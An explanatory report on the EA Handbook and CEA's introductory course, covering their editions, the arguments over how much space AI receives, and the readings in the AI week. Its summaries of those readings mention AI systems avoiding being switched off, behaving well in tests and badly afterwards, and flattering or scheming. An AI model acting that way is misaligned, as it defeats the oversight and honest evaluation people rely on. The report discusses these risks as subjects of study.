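# The EA Handbook and the Introductory EA Program as a route into AI safety

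## What the EA Handbook and the Introductory EA Program are

The EA Handbook is a free online collection of introductory readings about effective altruism (EA). The Introductory EA Program is an eight-week course in which small groups discuss those readings. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organization that supports the EA community, publishes the Handbook and runs the course online. Student and city groups around the world run their own versions. One of the eight weeks deals with AI and introduces newcomers to a structured argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

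EA is both a project and a community. In *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook*, the Handbook's front page on the EA Forum (the community's discussion site), CEA describes EA as an attempt to find the best ways to do good and act on them. Much of the work is comparing cause areas, the broad problems to which someone might give money or a career, such as global health, farmed animals or AI. People judge near-term causes, chiefly global health and animal welfare, mainly by their effects on humans and animals alive now or soon. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral tasks today. Many longtermists work on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential). AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

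CEA tells participants at the start of its syllabus, *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, that most people in EA agree the community should split its resources between problems but disagree about how much each should get. An introductory course can't stay out of that disagreement entirely, because its authors have to choose what to cover in its eight weeks.

### The course in late 2026

CEA's course page, *Intro to effective altruism*, advertised a round starting on November 2. Participants spend about two hours a week on readings, podcasts or videos, then 90 minutes in an online discussion with four to eight participants and a facilitator. The course is free because donors cover the cost. Applicants must be over 18, have a reliable internet connection and speak English well enough for a group discussion, but they need no prior knowledge of EA. CEA reports more than 3,000 learners in over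 50 countries but doesn't say over what period.

The weekly topics follow the Handbook's eight chapters. The reading times are those on the Handbook's front page.

| Week | Topic | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The effectiveness mindset: why to compare ways of helping, and how to seek the truth rather than defend one's existing views | 90 min |
| 2 | Differences in impact: global poverty, and rough numerical estimates of how much good an action does | 130 min |
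| 3 | Radical empathy: whether non-human animals matter morally, and factory farming | 67 min |
| 4 | Existential risk, with a human-made pandemic as the main example | 49 min |
| 5 | Longtermism, views of what the future could look like, and forecasting | 67 min |
| 6 | Advanced AI, strategies to prevent a catastrophe, and s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) | 96 min |
| 7 | Criticisms of the ideas so far, and the participant's own doubts | 105 min |
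| 8 | Applying the ideas to one's life and career | 51 min |

Participants read about AI in week six, after poverty, animals and pandemics. Week four leads up to this by introducing the idea that humanity could destroy its long-term potential. In week five, participants read why the long-term future might matter so much, which CEA says can strengthen the case for reducing extinction risks. The week of criticism comes directly after the week on AI. Someone who signs up may not expect any of this, since the five sample questions on the course page don't mention AI and are about whom to help, how much better the best options are than the rest, pandemics, climate change and careers.

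Some participants drop out before week six. In its *CEA Groups Q4 ’21 & Q1 ’22 update* (2022), CEA reported attrition of around 30% in its online programs. Under a stricter standard that required a write-up for each missed session, 20% to 55% of participants completed. In the exit survey, 40% to 50% of participants in the introductory program answered at least nine of ten multiple-choice questions correctly. CEA took this as a sign that participants were learning the concepts reasonably accurately, though people who dropped out seem unlikely to have filled in the survey.

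### How the Handbook, the online course and local fellowships relate

A newcomer can read the Handbook alone, join CEA's online course, or join a local group's version, often called an introductory fellowship. CEA offers groups that run their own a syllabus and a facilitator guide, *What's the point of the Introduction to Effective Altruism Program?*, in which it encourages facilitators to adapt the material to their participants and their own style. CEA's own versions also differ a little. Expected value, which means weighing each possible outcome by its probability, is in week three on the course page but chapter four of the Handbook.

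CEA has not tried to draw everyone into its online course. In *Should you organise your own introductory EA program*, Abele, Buhl and Jurczyk advised most groups to run a local program if they had the time, the confidence and at least three people who would almost certainly keep attending. Groups with less capacity could lead their own members through a round of the online course or send them to it. The advice rested partly on a comparison by Marie Buhl, who supported local organizers. Participants in local programs spent about four hours a week on the material, compared with three in CEA's online course, and made an average of three friends rather than two. They also reported a stronger sense of belonging, but were about equally likely to recommend the program to a friend. All the programs met online, so the comparison could not show what meeting in person adds. A group with a capable organizer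 might also have done better under either arrangement.

### Where the fellowship format came from

Student groups ran fellowships years before CEA had a standard syllabus to give them. Kuhn's *Student group notes #6* describes an early one at Harvard, a "philanthropy fellowship" built around talks and dinners with visiting speakers rather than readings, which ended with a fundraiser. The promised speakers included the philosopher Peter Singer. Applicants filled in a form and had a short interview, although the organizers turned away only a couple of people. Kuhn theorized that students value a group more if it seems hard to get into, and that they attend more reliably if they commit at the start of term.

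The Arete Fellowship, whose Greek name roughly means excellence or virtue, also comes from Harvard; Yale had a separate fellowship. In the summer of 2018 the Harvard group appointed a fellowship chair, who archived the old materials and wrote a new nine-week course from scratch, with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion over dinner each week. *The Arete Fellowship*, a 2019 post by the outgoing chair, reports that 43 of that year's 45 fellows finished and that about half were still involved in the club to some degree. The chair also offered the materials to anyone who wanted them. Within two semesters, groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford and several other universities had adopted the model.

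Yale's group had been running its fellowship for several years by 2020, when it held a summer round online with organizers from McGill and Northeastern, where the EA groups were new. Jessica McCurdy, one of the organizers, describes the round in *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*. Eighty people applied for 16 places. The fellowship had become a way to start groups as well as teach ideas. Nine of the 11 fellows from McGill and Northeastern went on to join their groups' boards. McCurdy cautioned that it was the first pandemic summer, when students had free time and wanted company, and that an ordinary Yale round produced two or three board members.

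CEA's online course also came out of the pandemic. *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month* (Chua and Abele, 2021) traces it to 2020, when Stanford's group opened its introductory fellowship to people anywhere in the world and Oxford's did the same with a more advanced one. Those efforts grew into EA Virtual Programs, which CEA says it launched in the first quarter of 2021 with over 600 participants and 100 facilitators (*CEA update, Q1 2021*, 2021). By the middle of that year, 959 people had taken part across all the virtual programs, including the introductory course. The organizers also dropped the word "fellowship". According to Chua, Abele thought that the word suggested a selective, funded program and that misleading people would hurt EA's reputation. Many student groups have kept the word.

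The standard syllabus has similar origins. Oxford's group developed the eight-week curriculum with CEA, as Buhl and Tan (2022) explain in *A collection of resources for Intro Fellowship organisers*, and by January 2022 CEA was using it for the online course. The course is thus older than the current edition of the Handbook, although CEA now describes it as based on the Handbook. CEA's syllabus has since influenced student groups in turn. In *Redesigning the Intro Fellowship*, an organizer at the University of Florida describes the Arete Fellowship as largely based on CEA's syllabus, with variation from school to school.

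### How groups adapt the material

Some groups change the syllabus. The Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society's 2021 *Introductory Fellowship* shares whole passages with CEA's syllabus and also lasts eight weeks, but it has no week on AI. AI is one of six headings in the optional reading for week five, on existential risk, alongside topics such as pandemics, climate change and nuclear security. The course spends a full week on animals, with a documentary about factory farming among the core materials, and another week on which causes to choose. A Swarthmore student could finish it having read far less about AI than someone who took CEA's course.

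Other groups keep CEA's text but change how the sessions run. EA Hungary uses a copy of CEA's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* in two-hour sessions, with an hour of reading followed by an hour of discussion, and marks some articles as extras so that the reading fits. Harvard EA likewise gives about half of each two-hour Arete meeting to reading, and refers people from outside the university to CEA's online course. EA NUS, at the National University of Singapore, opens its syllabus with the same introduction as CEA's.

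Shorter versions are also common. Effective Altruism South Africa (2025) advertised a six-week program for October to December 2025, with three to four hours of work a week, run jointly with groups in Cape Town, Johannesburg, Zimbabwe, Rwanda and Namibia. UChicago EA's *Introductory Fellowship* also takes six weeks, while Columbia EA (2025) kept its fall 2025 Arete Fellowship at eight weeks. Shorter programs can leave out some cause areas. Jan Wehner, an organizer of a four-week fellowship in Rotterdam, wrote in a comment on Buhl and Tan's post that the group had been unable to fit in animal welfare.

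The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out* (2024) describes a local evening session on critiques of EA. The undergraduate leader reminded the four fellows at the table that the group worked better when everyone did the readings, then turned to a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, a journalist whom the Herald identifies as an effective altruist. The leader's discussion guide followed the model of other EA curricula around the country.

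Groups have recently started running the course online in the summer, before the academic year starts. Yale's group tried it in 2025. *College students you should run a virtual summer EA intro* (2026) reports that Princeton's group had more than 130 sign-ups and ten facilitators for 14 cohorts for summer 2026, and that Harvard, Brown and MIT were testing the same idea.

CEA's figures do not show how many groups use its syllabus. Buhl and Tan wrote that "a large number of groups" ran it, and used the same phrase for Harvard's Arete curriculum. In *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023), CEA reported on a December 2022 census in which 309 groups described themselves as active, 150 of them at universities. CEA estimated that about 63 other active groups had not replied. Introductory fellowships were mainly run by university groups, national groups and groups for people with a shared affiliation,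 such as a religion. Most groups of other types had held none that year. Groups that ran one had a median of 15.5 participants. The census summary does not break down the results by syllabus.

In 2025, local groups seem to have mattered at least as much as the online course. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports 769 graduates that year across all of CEA's online courses, not only the introductory one, up from 561 in 2024. About 700 people finished introductory fellowships in 2025 at groups in CEA's main support program, and 235 more did so at a small set of universities where CEA was piloting closer support. So more people finished an introduction to EA locally than through CEA's own course, even without counting groups outside those two programs. What local participants read about AI depended partly on their organizers.

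### The four editions

The Handbook has changed more than the course has. CEA has brought out four editions:

- 2015: the first edition.
- 2018: the second edition, which set off a dispute over how much of it concerned AI.
- 2020: the third edition, CEA's replacement for the disputed one.
- 2022: the fourth and current edition, in eight chapters that match the weeks of the course.

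## The second and third editions and the dispute over AI's share

The first edition, which Ryan Carey edited and released in April 2015, had almost nothing about AI. It contained an introduction by Peter Singer and the philosopher William MacAskill and 24 short pieces in five parts. One of the five pieces on choosing a cause was about preventing human extinction. The others included a case for giving overseas and an essay by Singer on speciesism, or prejudice against other species. Only one title concerned AI, and it belonged to the piece on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. That piece was in the last part, where the leaders of seven organizations described their own work.

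### The 2018 edition and the complaint

CEA released the second edition on May 2, 2018. Max Dalton and Stefan Schubert chose the contents, a mix of essays and edited conference talks, after consulting Carey. In *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*, Dalton (2018) hoped the book would become a reference point for newcomers and a summary for local groups to share with their members. Dalton added that comparing it with the 2015 book was a good way to see how much intellectual progress the community had made. The new edition had three articles on AI and one each on global poverty and animal welfare.

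Objections first appeared on the EA Facebook page. On May 4, a commenter who had kept quiet to avoid causing conflict raised them on the Forum, reporting that AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes. Catherine Low, another critic, had pointed out that the poverty and animal articles each spent more than half their length on reasons a reader might not choose that cause, and much of that space went to the long-term future. The commenter's figure for AI did not include those passages. The commenter thought that anyone who read the book would conclude that the community had settled on AI as the most important problem.

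Only 16% of respondents to the EA Survey, a regular poll of people involved in EA, ranked AI as their top cause. Among respondents who worked full-time at a non-profit, 11% ranked AI first, 44% poverty and 6% animal welfare.

The two main figures measure different things. A person who ranks poverty first may still want an introduction to spend a lot of space on AI, and the 45.7% figure covers only the pages on causes. Even so, the gap is large, and the slant of the poverty and animal articles made it worse.

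Others liked the book, and one commenter praised it as high-quality and representative of EA's current priorities. Someone replied that CEA was "smuggling" its own view of what the priorities should be into a description of what they were. JoshP, a Forum user, enjoyed the edition but asked how CEA had chosen the causes, and noted that it did less than the previous edition to answer objections to EA. JoshP also thought the reading list at the end didn't fit, because it recommended general introductions to EA after a book mostly about the long-term future.

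### Counting staff instead of survey answers

The most substantial defense of the page count came from a commenter who thought the survey had polled the wrong people. The commenter counted the staff of the 17 organizations that had posted updates in roughly the last six issues of the EA newsletter, grouping them by each organization's main focus. Of 189 people, 124 worked at organizations focused on the far future, 42 at poverty organizations, and 23 at animal organizations. The commenter argued that 45% for AI "wouldn't be wildly off-kilter" if the Handbook was meant to reflect how people working full-time in EA spent their time.

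The result depends on which organizations are included. Five of the 17 worked across causes or on the community itself: CEA, the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the funder Open Philanthropy, the Center for Applied Rationality and Rethink Charity. The commenter put the first four under the far future and the last under poverty. The commenter also put three university research centers at Oxford and Cambridge under the far future, although the list included no university researchers on poverty or animals.

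| Organizations counted | Far future | Poverty | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, as posted | 124 of 189 (66%) | 42 (22%) | 23 (12%) |
| Without Open Philanthropy | 103 of 168 (61%) | 42 (25%) | 23 (14%) |
| Without the three university centers | 86 of 151 (57%) | 42 (28%) | 23 (15%) |
| Without the five general organizations | 70 of 124 (56%) | 31 (25%) | 23 (19%) |
| Without the general organizations or the university centers | 32 of 86 (37%) | 31 (36%) | 23 (27%) |

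Any one of these changes alone leaves the far future with a majority. Removing both the general organizations and the university centers eliminates that majority and leaves the far future and poverty almost equal. Adding 60 people at poverty or animal organizations to the original list would also bring the far future's share just below half.

Commenters at the time said the count left out many people and organizations. One called the method "pretty suspicious" because someone who joins a development charity or a government department to do the most good is working on EA's aims full-time, but such employers have no reason to send updates to an EA newsletter. Another listed animal organizations that the count had missed, including Sentience Politics, the Good Food Institute and the Humane League, and wanted it to include people who earn money to donate it. The count's author replied that it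 was an indicative sample, chosen by a simple rule partly to avoid suspicion of cherry-picking. The author conceded that the margin of error was large, but said it was not large enough to change the conclusion.

The count also doesn't show how many people worked on AI. Matching 45.7% of the pages would have required about 86 of the 189 people, or roughly 70% of the far-future staff, to work on AI. The commenter was fairly sure that a majority of the far-future staff did, but a bare majority of them would be only a third of the total.

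### Whose views an introduction should represent

The commenter who made the count doubted that staff numbers should decide how many pages each cause got. The same comment ended with the more ambitious claim that the people most involved in EA lean toward the far future, and AI in particular, because they have better access to the reasons, and the reasons favor those causes. If that is right, an introduction should follow the people who have thought hardest, much as a physics textbook follows physicists. But calling one group "most involved" already assumes an answer, since a newsletter's contributors and aid workers who took up the job after reading Singer are both committed. The commenter who had raised the 45.7% figure saw the same circularity in both camps, including in a preference for the survey.

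This is why much of the 2018 argument was about the title. Several people wanted a name such as "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism", so that newcomers would not mistake one organization's judgment for the community's. Others asked CEA to let groups such as the charity evaluators GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators help shape the contents. Few people objected to CEA publishing its opinions about causes.

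Dalton agreed that it had been a mistake not to consult more widely, and promised to ask other organizations what to include. But Dalton doubted that democracy suited editorial decisions, and wrote that EA's "electorate" was ill-defined anyway. Dalton added that if no compromise worked, CEA would put its own name on the book.

### Dalton's defense and what CEA changed

Dalton also defended the three articles on AI, arguing that AI risk is more unusual than global health or animal welfare and easier to misinterpret, so several articles could supply background and nuance that one could not. This argument has some merit, since most readers already know what malaria is and why it is bad, while few have met a careful argument that a machine might be dangerous. But it justifies explaining AI at length, not explaining other subjects briefly or grudgingly. And a newcomer who doesn't know why AI has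 more pages will probably assume that it matters more.

Dalton gave a separate explanation for the poverty and animal articles. CEA had commissioned them together with an article on the long-term future, and all three followed one plan, meant to show how many assumptions lie behind any choice of cause: the case for the cause, common concerns about it, and reasons not to choose it. The articles on AI, biosecurity and government were mostly conference talks and did not follow this plan, so AI, which had the most pages, did not get the same treatment. Dalton apologized for how the articles came across and said that CEA had not meant to push AI safety as the only thing worth working on.

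In a later reply, Dalton admitted that it had also been a mistake not to look more widely for articles on poverty and animals when the Handbook became a book. The Handbook had grown out of a series of pages on CEA's website, so it used only material that CEA had produced or that speakers had presented at its events. Dalton was blunter when answering JoshP about the choice of causes. CEA thought the best use of its efforts was probably to work on the long-term future in several different ways, and Dalton wrote that it had chosen the Handbook's contents accordingly. This explains the contents better than the risk of misinterpretation does.

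After the criticism, Dalton announced that CEA had finished the smaller changes and would add four articles:

- 80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems;
- a forthcoming piece, also from 80,000 Hours, on how a community can divide its efforts between causes;
- the Sentience Institute's summaries of basic questions in animal advocacy;
- David Roodman's research for GiveWell on whether treating children for intestinal worms works.

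Two of the four would have strengthened the causes that critics thought CEA had slighted. Dalton then added a note saying that CEA had made the third edition a lower priority because of a change of leadership and the launch of a new Forum. The note said CEA could not commit to a date.

A critic wrote in 2022 that CEA had promised changes, deprioritized them and left the Handbook alone for years. This is fair about the larger changes, but CEA did relabel the book. CEA's *Mistakes we've made*, last updated in January 2024, says that CEA edited the second edition to make clearer that it was CEA's own project, consulted more widely, especially among critics, and used the feedback in a later edition. It also concedes the main charge, that CEA had presented the book as an account of EA in general when its contents reflected what some of CEA's staff believed. CEA had five executive directors or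 CEOs between 2016 and 2019, the last of them Dalton, and it blames some of its failures to follow through in those years on having too many projects.

*EA still needs an updated and representative introductory...*, a 2019 post on the Forum, reports that many people had gone back to recommending *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's 2015 book, instead of the second edition. The book gives much more attention to global poverty. But according to the post, it was out of date, on climate change for instance, and the discussion of how to replace it had stalled.

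### The third edition

Aaron Gertler, then at CEA, started the replacement in 2020. He published it as a series of Forum posts instead of a PDF so that readers could comment on each piece and CEA could revise it. The first installment covered only the motivation for EA and had no section on existential risk. Gertler had asked the community to suggest readings, and warned that any introduction was likely to lean toward some views, even unintentionally.

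CEA later asked Gertler to turn the curriculum of the introductory fellowship into a full Handbook. *The Effective Altruism Handbook*, as it stood in May 2022, had eight sections in this order:

1. The Effectiveness Mindset
2. Differences in Impact
3. Expanding Our Compassion
4. Longtermism
5. Existential Risk
6. Emerging Technologies
7. What Might We Be Missing?
8. Putting it into Practice

AI shared the sixth section with biological risks. AI had a much smaller place than in 2018, but it now followed two sections on why the long-term future matters and how humanity might lose that future.

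### The 2022 exchange over the order

The argument resumed in 2022 in the comments on *EA is more than longtermism*, a Forum post that asked whether longtermism had taken over EA. Michael Plant, a critic of longtermism, counted three longtermist sections among the five on causes in the fellowship's curriculum and saw no critiques of longtermism. He recalled Gertler telling him that non-longtermists had contributed little or nothing to the curriculum. Another critic concluded that CEA had repeated the mistake of 2018.

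Dalton, by then CEA's executive director, remembered consulting some non-longtermists, including earlier critics. Gertler gave more detail, saying that the Handbook and the fellowship curriculum had never been identical and that four people in global development and animal welfare had been asked for feedback. Plant and Sella Nevo sent useful comments, while the other two replied but gave no feedback. About a dozen test readers also commented, with at least three on each section. This was more consultation than the critic had realized, but still not much for a book with "EA" in its title.

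Gertler considered the third edition much more balanced than the second. Gertler counted the first three sections as near-term, four as longtermist if the one on careers was included, and the section of criticism as neutral. The critic disputed that the first three were near-term, arguing that most of their required readings taught general principles, namely that helping some people means not helping others, that one person can make a difference, and that moral concern should extend further than it does. Exceptions included a case against speciesism and an essay on cost-effectiveness in global health. But the next three sections argued for specific conclusions, with titles such as "The case for reducing existential risk" and "The case for strong longtermism".

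Gertler replied that the principles came with near-term examples. The reading on triage ends with global development, and one on fringe ideas is about the welfare of wild animals. In the two fellowships Gertler had led, participants spent the first three weeks talking almost entirely about near-term causes, and Gertler expected any reader to leave those weeks with a strong impression that EA cares about people and animals alive today. Longtermism and AI took more explaining; population ethics, which asks among other things whether it is good to create happy people, took most of a session. Gertler's defense was close to Dalton's in 2018, but also drew on some teaching experience. The critic found Gertler's experience helpful but wanted a more rigorous study of how participants respond.

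The two descriptions are compatible. Someone can spend three weeks discussing poverty and animals as illustrations of a principle without reading a detailed case for working on either. Gertler came close to granting this, and called the lack of detailed pieces on causes such as malaria prevention or vitamin supplements "a real gap".

They also disagreed about the criticism section. Gertler pointed out that it included a required reading on Pascal's mugging, the problem that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can seem to outweigh everything else. The critic replied that this problem was not specific to longtermism, and that the section did not address the most common objection, that the far future is very hard to influence. Gertler assumed that was correct and agreed that more material would help. Both of Gertler's groups had raised the objection on their own, so its absence had been easy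 to miss. Gertler did not claim that the edition was representative, and had left CEA with 19 pages of notes on possible changes.

### The aim of 70% to 80%

In the same discussion, Dalton said that where CEA had to divide content between causes, as in the Handbook or at its EA Global conferences, it wanted to represent the range of expert views on which causes matter most. Dalton guessed that perhaps 70% to 80% of expert opinion favored work motivated by longtermism or aimed at existential risks, so CEA was aiming for about that share of its content to be longtermist. It was not trying to weight causes equally or to mirror the EA Survey. The figure covered pandemics and other existential risks as well as AI.

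Dalton thought the introductory curriculum fitted the aim. Measured by sections, it falls short, since Gertler counted four of eight as longtermist (50%) and Plant counted three of five (60%). Counting only the required readings that argue for a particular cause, as the critic preferred, would give a higher share.

The 2018 question of whose views to represent now became one of who counted as an expert. Dalton wanted a survey of people who had spent more than a year thinking about how to rank causes, and had tried a couple of times to commission one, without success. Linch, another commenter and a committed longtermist, objected that such a panel would not be neutral, because it would include hardly anyone who heard about EA in 2013 and immediately began earning money to give to poverty charities. Plant added that people who disagree with the prevailing view tend to leave, and that if an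 organization hires only people who share a worldview, hiring more of them adds no evidence for it. The same objection applies to the 2018 headcount.

In survey results from 2019 and 2020 posted in the thread, less involved respondents clearly preferred near-term causes. The most involved, roughly the staff of EA organizations and group leaders, strongly preferred longtermist causes, though on average they still rated near-term ones around the middle of the scale. Either group could plausibly represent "the community", and an introduction to EA would look very different depending on which one was chosen.

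Dalton acknowledged that deferring to experts would not solve the problem, since CEA would still have to choose them. After more research and conversations, Dalton revised the estimate and wrote that 60% was closer to the right share. CEA was by then preparing another edition, which Dalton had promised to show to critics and non-longtermists. Dalton, Rothman and the CEA Groups Team (2022) announced it that August in *Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook!*

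## The fourth edition and its week on AI

With the August 2022 edition, CEA wanted participants to remember ways of thinking more than conclusions about causes. Dalton and colleagues gave the examples of making tradeoffs, seeking the truth and scope sensitivity, which means caring more about a problem the more individuals it affects. CEA highlighted these concepts at the start of each chapter, reduced the emphasis on particular causes and added readings from the previous two years.

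CEA also moved existential risk ahead of longtermism. The main example, a human-made pandemic, would be terrible for people alive today, so a reader can take week four seriously without accepting any claim about future generations. Week five then presents longtermism as a further reason to care about existential risk. The same reasoning applies to AI if it could cause a catastrophe within the lifetimes of people alive today.

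Week seven became a week for participants' own doubts. CEA also added criticisms to every week, but put them in the optional reading, "More to explore", so participants can finish the course without opening any.

CEA consulted more systematically than it had in 2018, showing a draft to about 15 people, including critics of earlier editions and people from all the major cause areas. It then interviewed experienced facilitators and tried the material on a small online group. Stefan Schubert, who had helped choose the contents of the 2018 edition, objected to an early reading which argues that anyone who accepts four simple ideas, such as that helping more is better than helping less, already accepts EA. He pointed out that people may hold other beliefs that override those four, such as that they have special obligations to a particular group. Another commenter thought the material for the poverty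 week repeated that some charities do far more good than others without examining why, which could leave newcomers overconfident.

### The split between principles and causes

By CEA's rough count, the edition was 50% core principles, 30% longtermism and existential risk, 10% animal welfare and 10% global health and wellbeing. Longtermism and existential risk therefore made up 60% of the material outside the core principles, the share Dalton had settled on after first aiming for 70% to 80%.

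CEA mainly wanted to explain each area well, which again favored AI. It also wanted to roughly represent people who had been involved in EA for a long time, including founders, highly engaged members and people who study how to compare causes. It gave less weight to the full sample of EA Survey respondents. Based on rough research, Dalton had the impression that each of the groups CEA favored would on average give more than 60% of EA's future resources to longtermist causes.

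The opposing worry was that participants would "read the room" and conclude that they were meant to believe something CEA had not said outright. Dalton and colleagues admitted that the split still carried this risk. They hoped to reduce it through week seven, the criticisms of each cause, and a variety of framings in the last chapter.

### Reading times in 2022 and 2026

When CEA released the edition, it estimated the core reading time for each week. In 2026, the Handbook's front page on the EA Forum lists different times.

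| Week | August 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effectiveness mindset | 97 min | 90 min |
| 2. Differences in impact | 84 min | 130 min |
| 3. Radical empathy | 113 min | 67 min |
| 4. Existential risk | 132 min | 49 min |
| 5. Longtermism and the future | 59 min | 67 min |
| 6. AI | 115 min | 96 min |
| 7. Doubts and criticisms | 98 min | 105 min |
| 8. Next steps | 50 min | 51 min |
| Total | 748 min | 655 min |

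AI's share of the reading has hardly changed since 2022 and is still 15%. Weeks four to six together fell from 41% to 32%, while the week on poverty grew from 11% to 20%. In 2026, AI accounts for 23% of the reading in weeks two to six, the weeks built around causes, compared with 45.7% of the pages on causes in the 2018 edition. The comparison is loose because weeks two to six also teach general tools, such as forecasting, but AI's share is clearly smaller than it was in 2018.

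These times may be too low, because the Forum seems to count only the text of its own posts. In the AI week, CEA asks participants to spend ten minutes on a paper hosted elsewhere and ten minutes skimming part of an article by 80,000 Hours. Lizka's *Intro to AI risk* (2022), a separate reading list, shows that the Forum counts its post about that article as a five-minute read. If the 96 minutes leave out both ten-minute tasks, the AI week takes about 116 minutes, or 17% of the total, assuming that no other week has similar gaps. Other weeks may well have them. Week four's time has fallen by more than half even though CEA moved the material on expected value into that week, and some of its readings may now be on other sites.

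The times also exclude the discussions, the optional readings and probably most of the work on exercises. In an earlier syllabus for this edition, the week-five exercise had participants practice judging how confident to be in their answers. CEA introduced it by asking when human-level AI would arrive, so participants started thinking about AI a week before they read the case for worrying about it.

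### The readings on AI

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has revised the AI week since 2022. The table compares the core readings in its earlier, undated syllabus with those in a June 2026 copy of the chapter, *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*.

| Subject | Earlier syllabus | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why AI might be dangerous | Kelsey Piper's introduction; Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard | Piper's introduction; "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" |
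| When advanced AI might arrive | Holden Karnofsky on forecasts | Max Roser on expert forecasts |
| What people can do | Overview of AI governance; review of careers in AI safety research; part of 80,000 Hours' profile | Overview of AI governance; part of 80,000 Hours' profile |
| How to weigh evidence | Guide to Bayes' rule; two short essays | None |
| S-risks | Talk on s-risks | The same talk |

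"Managing AI Risks" came out in October 2023, so CEA must have added it after that. By December 30, 2024, the Forum's version of *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)* had the same headings as today, including the instruction to read that paper. The section numbers in the June 2026 copy skip four, and the Forum shows no section between three and five. The earlier syllabus covered Bayes' rule, a method for updating beliefs on new evidence, at that point, so CEA probably removed it without renumbering the rest.

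Both versions include Piper's article, a December 2018 piece for Vox written for people who know nothing about the subject. Piper argues that a very capable AI system could do enormous harm without any malice. Its designers might give it a goal that doesn't quite match what they want, and a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The article takes 43 minutes to read, almost half of the Forum's total for the week. In the comments on the Handbook's entry, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2020), two readers reported in 2025 that Vox had asked them to subscribe before they could finish it. Others posted a link to an archived copy.

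"Managing AI Risks", a short paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, warns of social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. It calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and on governments to oversee the most powerful systems. The paper shows newcomers that some of the field's most prominent scientists share the concern, which is harder to do with a journalist's article from 2018.

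An article by Roser, of the website Our World in Data, compares forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. According to Aldred's 2023 post *AI timelines*, which links to the article, Roser drew on 812 AI experts, 315 forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus and a detailed study by Cotra. The experts disagree widely, and many are very unsure of their own estimates. But most people who study the question think there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within 50 years. Roser concludes that, given the uncertainty, human-level AI could be far off or could arrive soon enough to leave people little time to prepare.

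Sam Clarke's governance overview describes the kinds of work that longtermists do on AI policy, from basic research on strategy to developing, advocating and implementing policies. Next is the profile that Hilton (2022) introduced on the Forum in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, of which CEA assigns only the section on what the reader can do to help. The options in Hilton's summary include technical safety research, policy work, operations, journalism and earning money to donate. In the summary, Hilton also gives an overall guess of about 10% for the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within 100 years, but notes that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others far above 50%.

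Cotra's and Karnofsky's essays and the career review are now optional. Cotra's is the biggest loss, because it is the only reading in either version that is mainly about why modern training methods in particular might produce a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. It compares people training a powerful AI with a child who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can test the candidates but can't easily tell an honest one from a flatterer or a schemer. Roser's article is a more natural replacement for Karnofsky's essay, since both deal with forecasts of advanced AI.

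Dropping Bayes' rule did not free much time for AI. The times listed in the earlier syllabus add up to 122 minutes, not counting the section from 80,000 Hours. Of those, 24 minutes were about evidence in general and 98 were about AI, which is about the same as the Forum's total today.

### How s-risks entered the syllabus

The core reading on s-risks is a 2017 talk by Max Daniel. He argues that s-risks, such as vast suffering among sentient software, are the worst existential risks and are likely enough to take seriously.

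Before the fourth edition, a student organizer complained on the Forum that CEA's online syllabus didn't mention s-risks in its material on longtermism or existential risk. The organizer worried about groupthink and thought newcomers would take longtermism to mean preventing extinction, although people who care about the far future can have other priorities. Many of the organizer's peers, by this account, already deferred to organizations such as 80,000 Hours without examining their own values. In a shorter version of the complaint, the organizer added that the syllabus ignored how animal advocacy might matter for the long-term future.

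Another organizer was open to some coverage of s-risks but worried that they might seem too strange to people who had spent only a few hours on EA. The organizer added that extra required reading makes busy participants more likely to skip some of it or drop out, and that a rushed treatment might encourage reckless attempts to help. The course also left out many other distinctive EA ideas. Half the content of the proposed readings came from one organization focused on s-risks, which could have exaggerated how many longtermists prioritize s-risks. The student organizer conceded that the proposal probably overcorrected. Someone else thought s-risks needn't sound stranger than extinction, because the basic idea is that the future could be very good or very bad. Gertler, who was maintaining the Handbook, asked for specific suggestions.

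The fourth edition addressed both complaints, though CEA did not say whether they had prompted the changes. The earlier syllabus required Daniel's talk in the AI week and a three-minute piece on longtermism and animal advocacy in week five. A commenter in the original discussion had preferred Daniel's talk to the proposed readings because it made s-risks seem more plausible, but thought it covered ways of reducing them only briefly. Putting the talk in the AI week also fits the original complaint poorly, because a newcomer who reads about longtermism in week five may already have equated it with preventing extinction before reaching the talk.

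### Why the counterarguments are easy to miss

None of the core readings in the AI week is mainly an argument against worrying about AI. CEA recommends seven readings that are, all of them optional and listed in the EA Handbook's *More to explore on 'Risks from Artificial Intelligence'* (2022). By CEA's estimates, they together take 115 minutes, longer than the Forum's total for the week's core reading.

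The longest of the seven pieces is Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case", which questions each step of the usual argument. Advanced systems might not pursue goals single-mindedly. Their goals might be close enough to human ones to do little harm, and superior intelligence might not be enough to overpower humanity. Another piece is a talk in which Ben Garfinkel assesses the arguments for prioritizing AI. The shorter pieces include one comparing predictions about AI with expectations of a messiah and one on how well humanity coordinates to avoid disasters.

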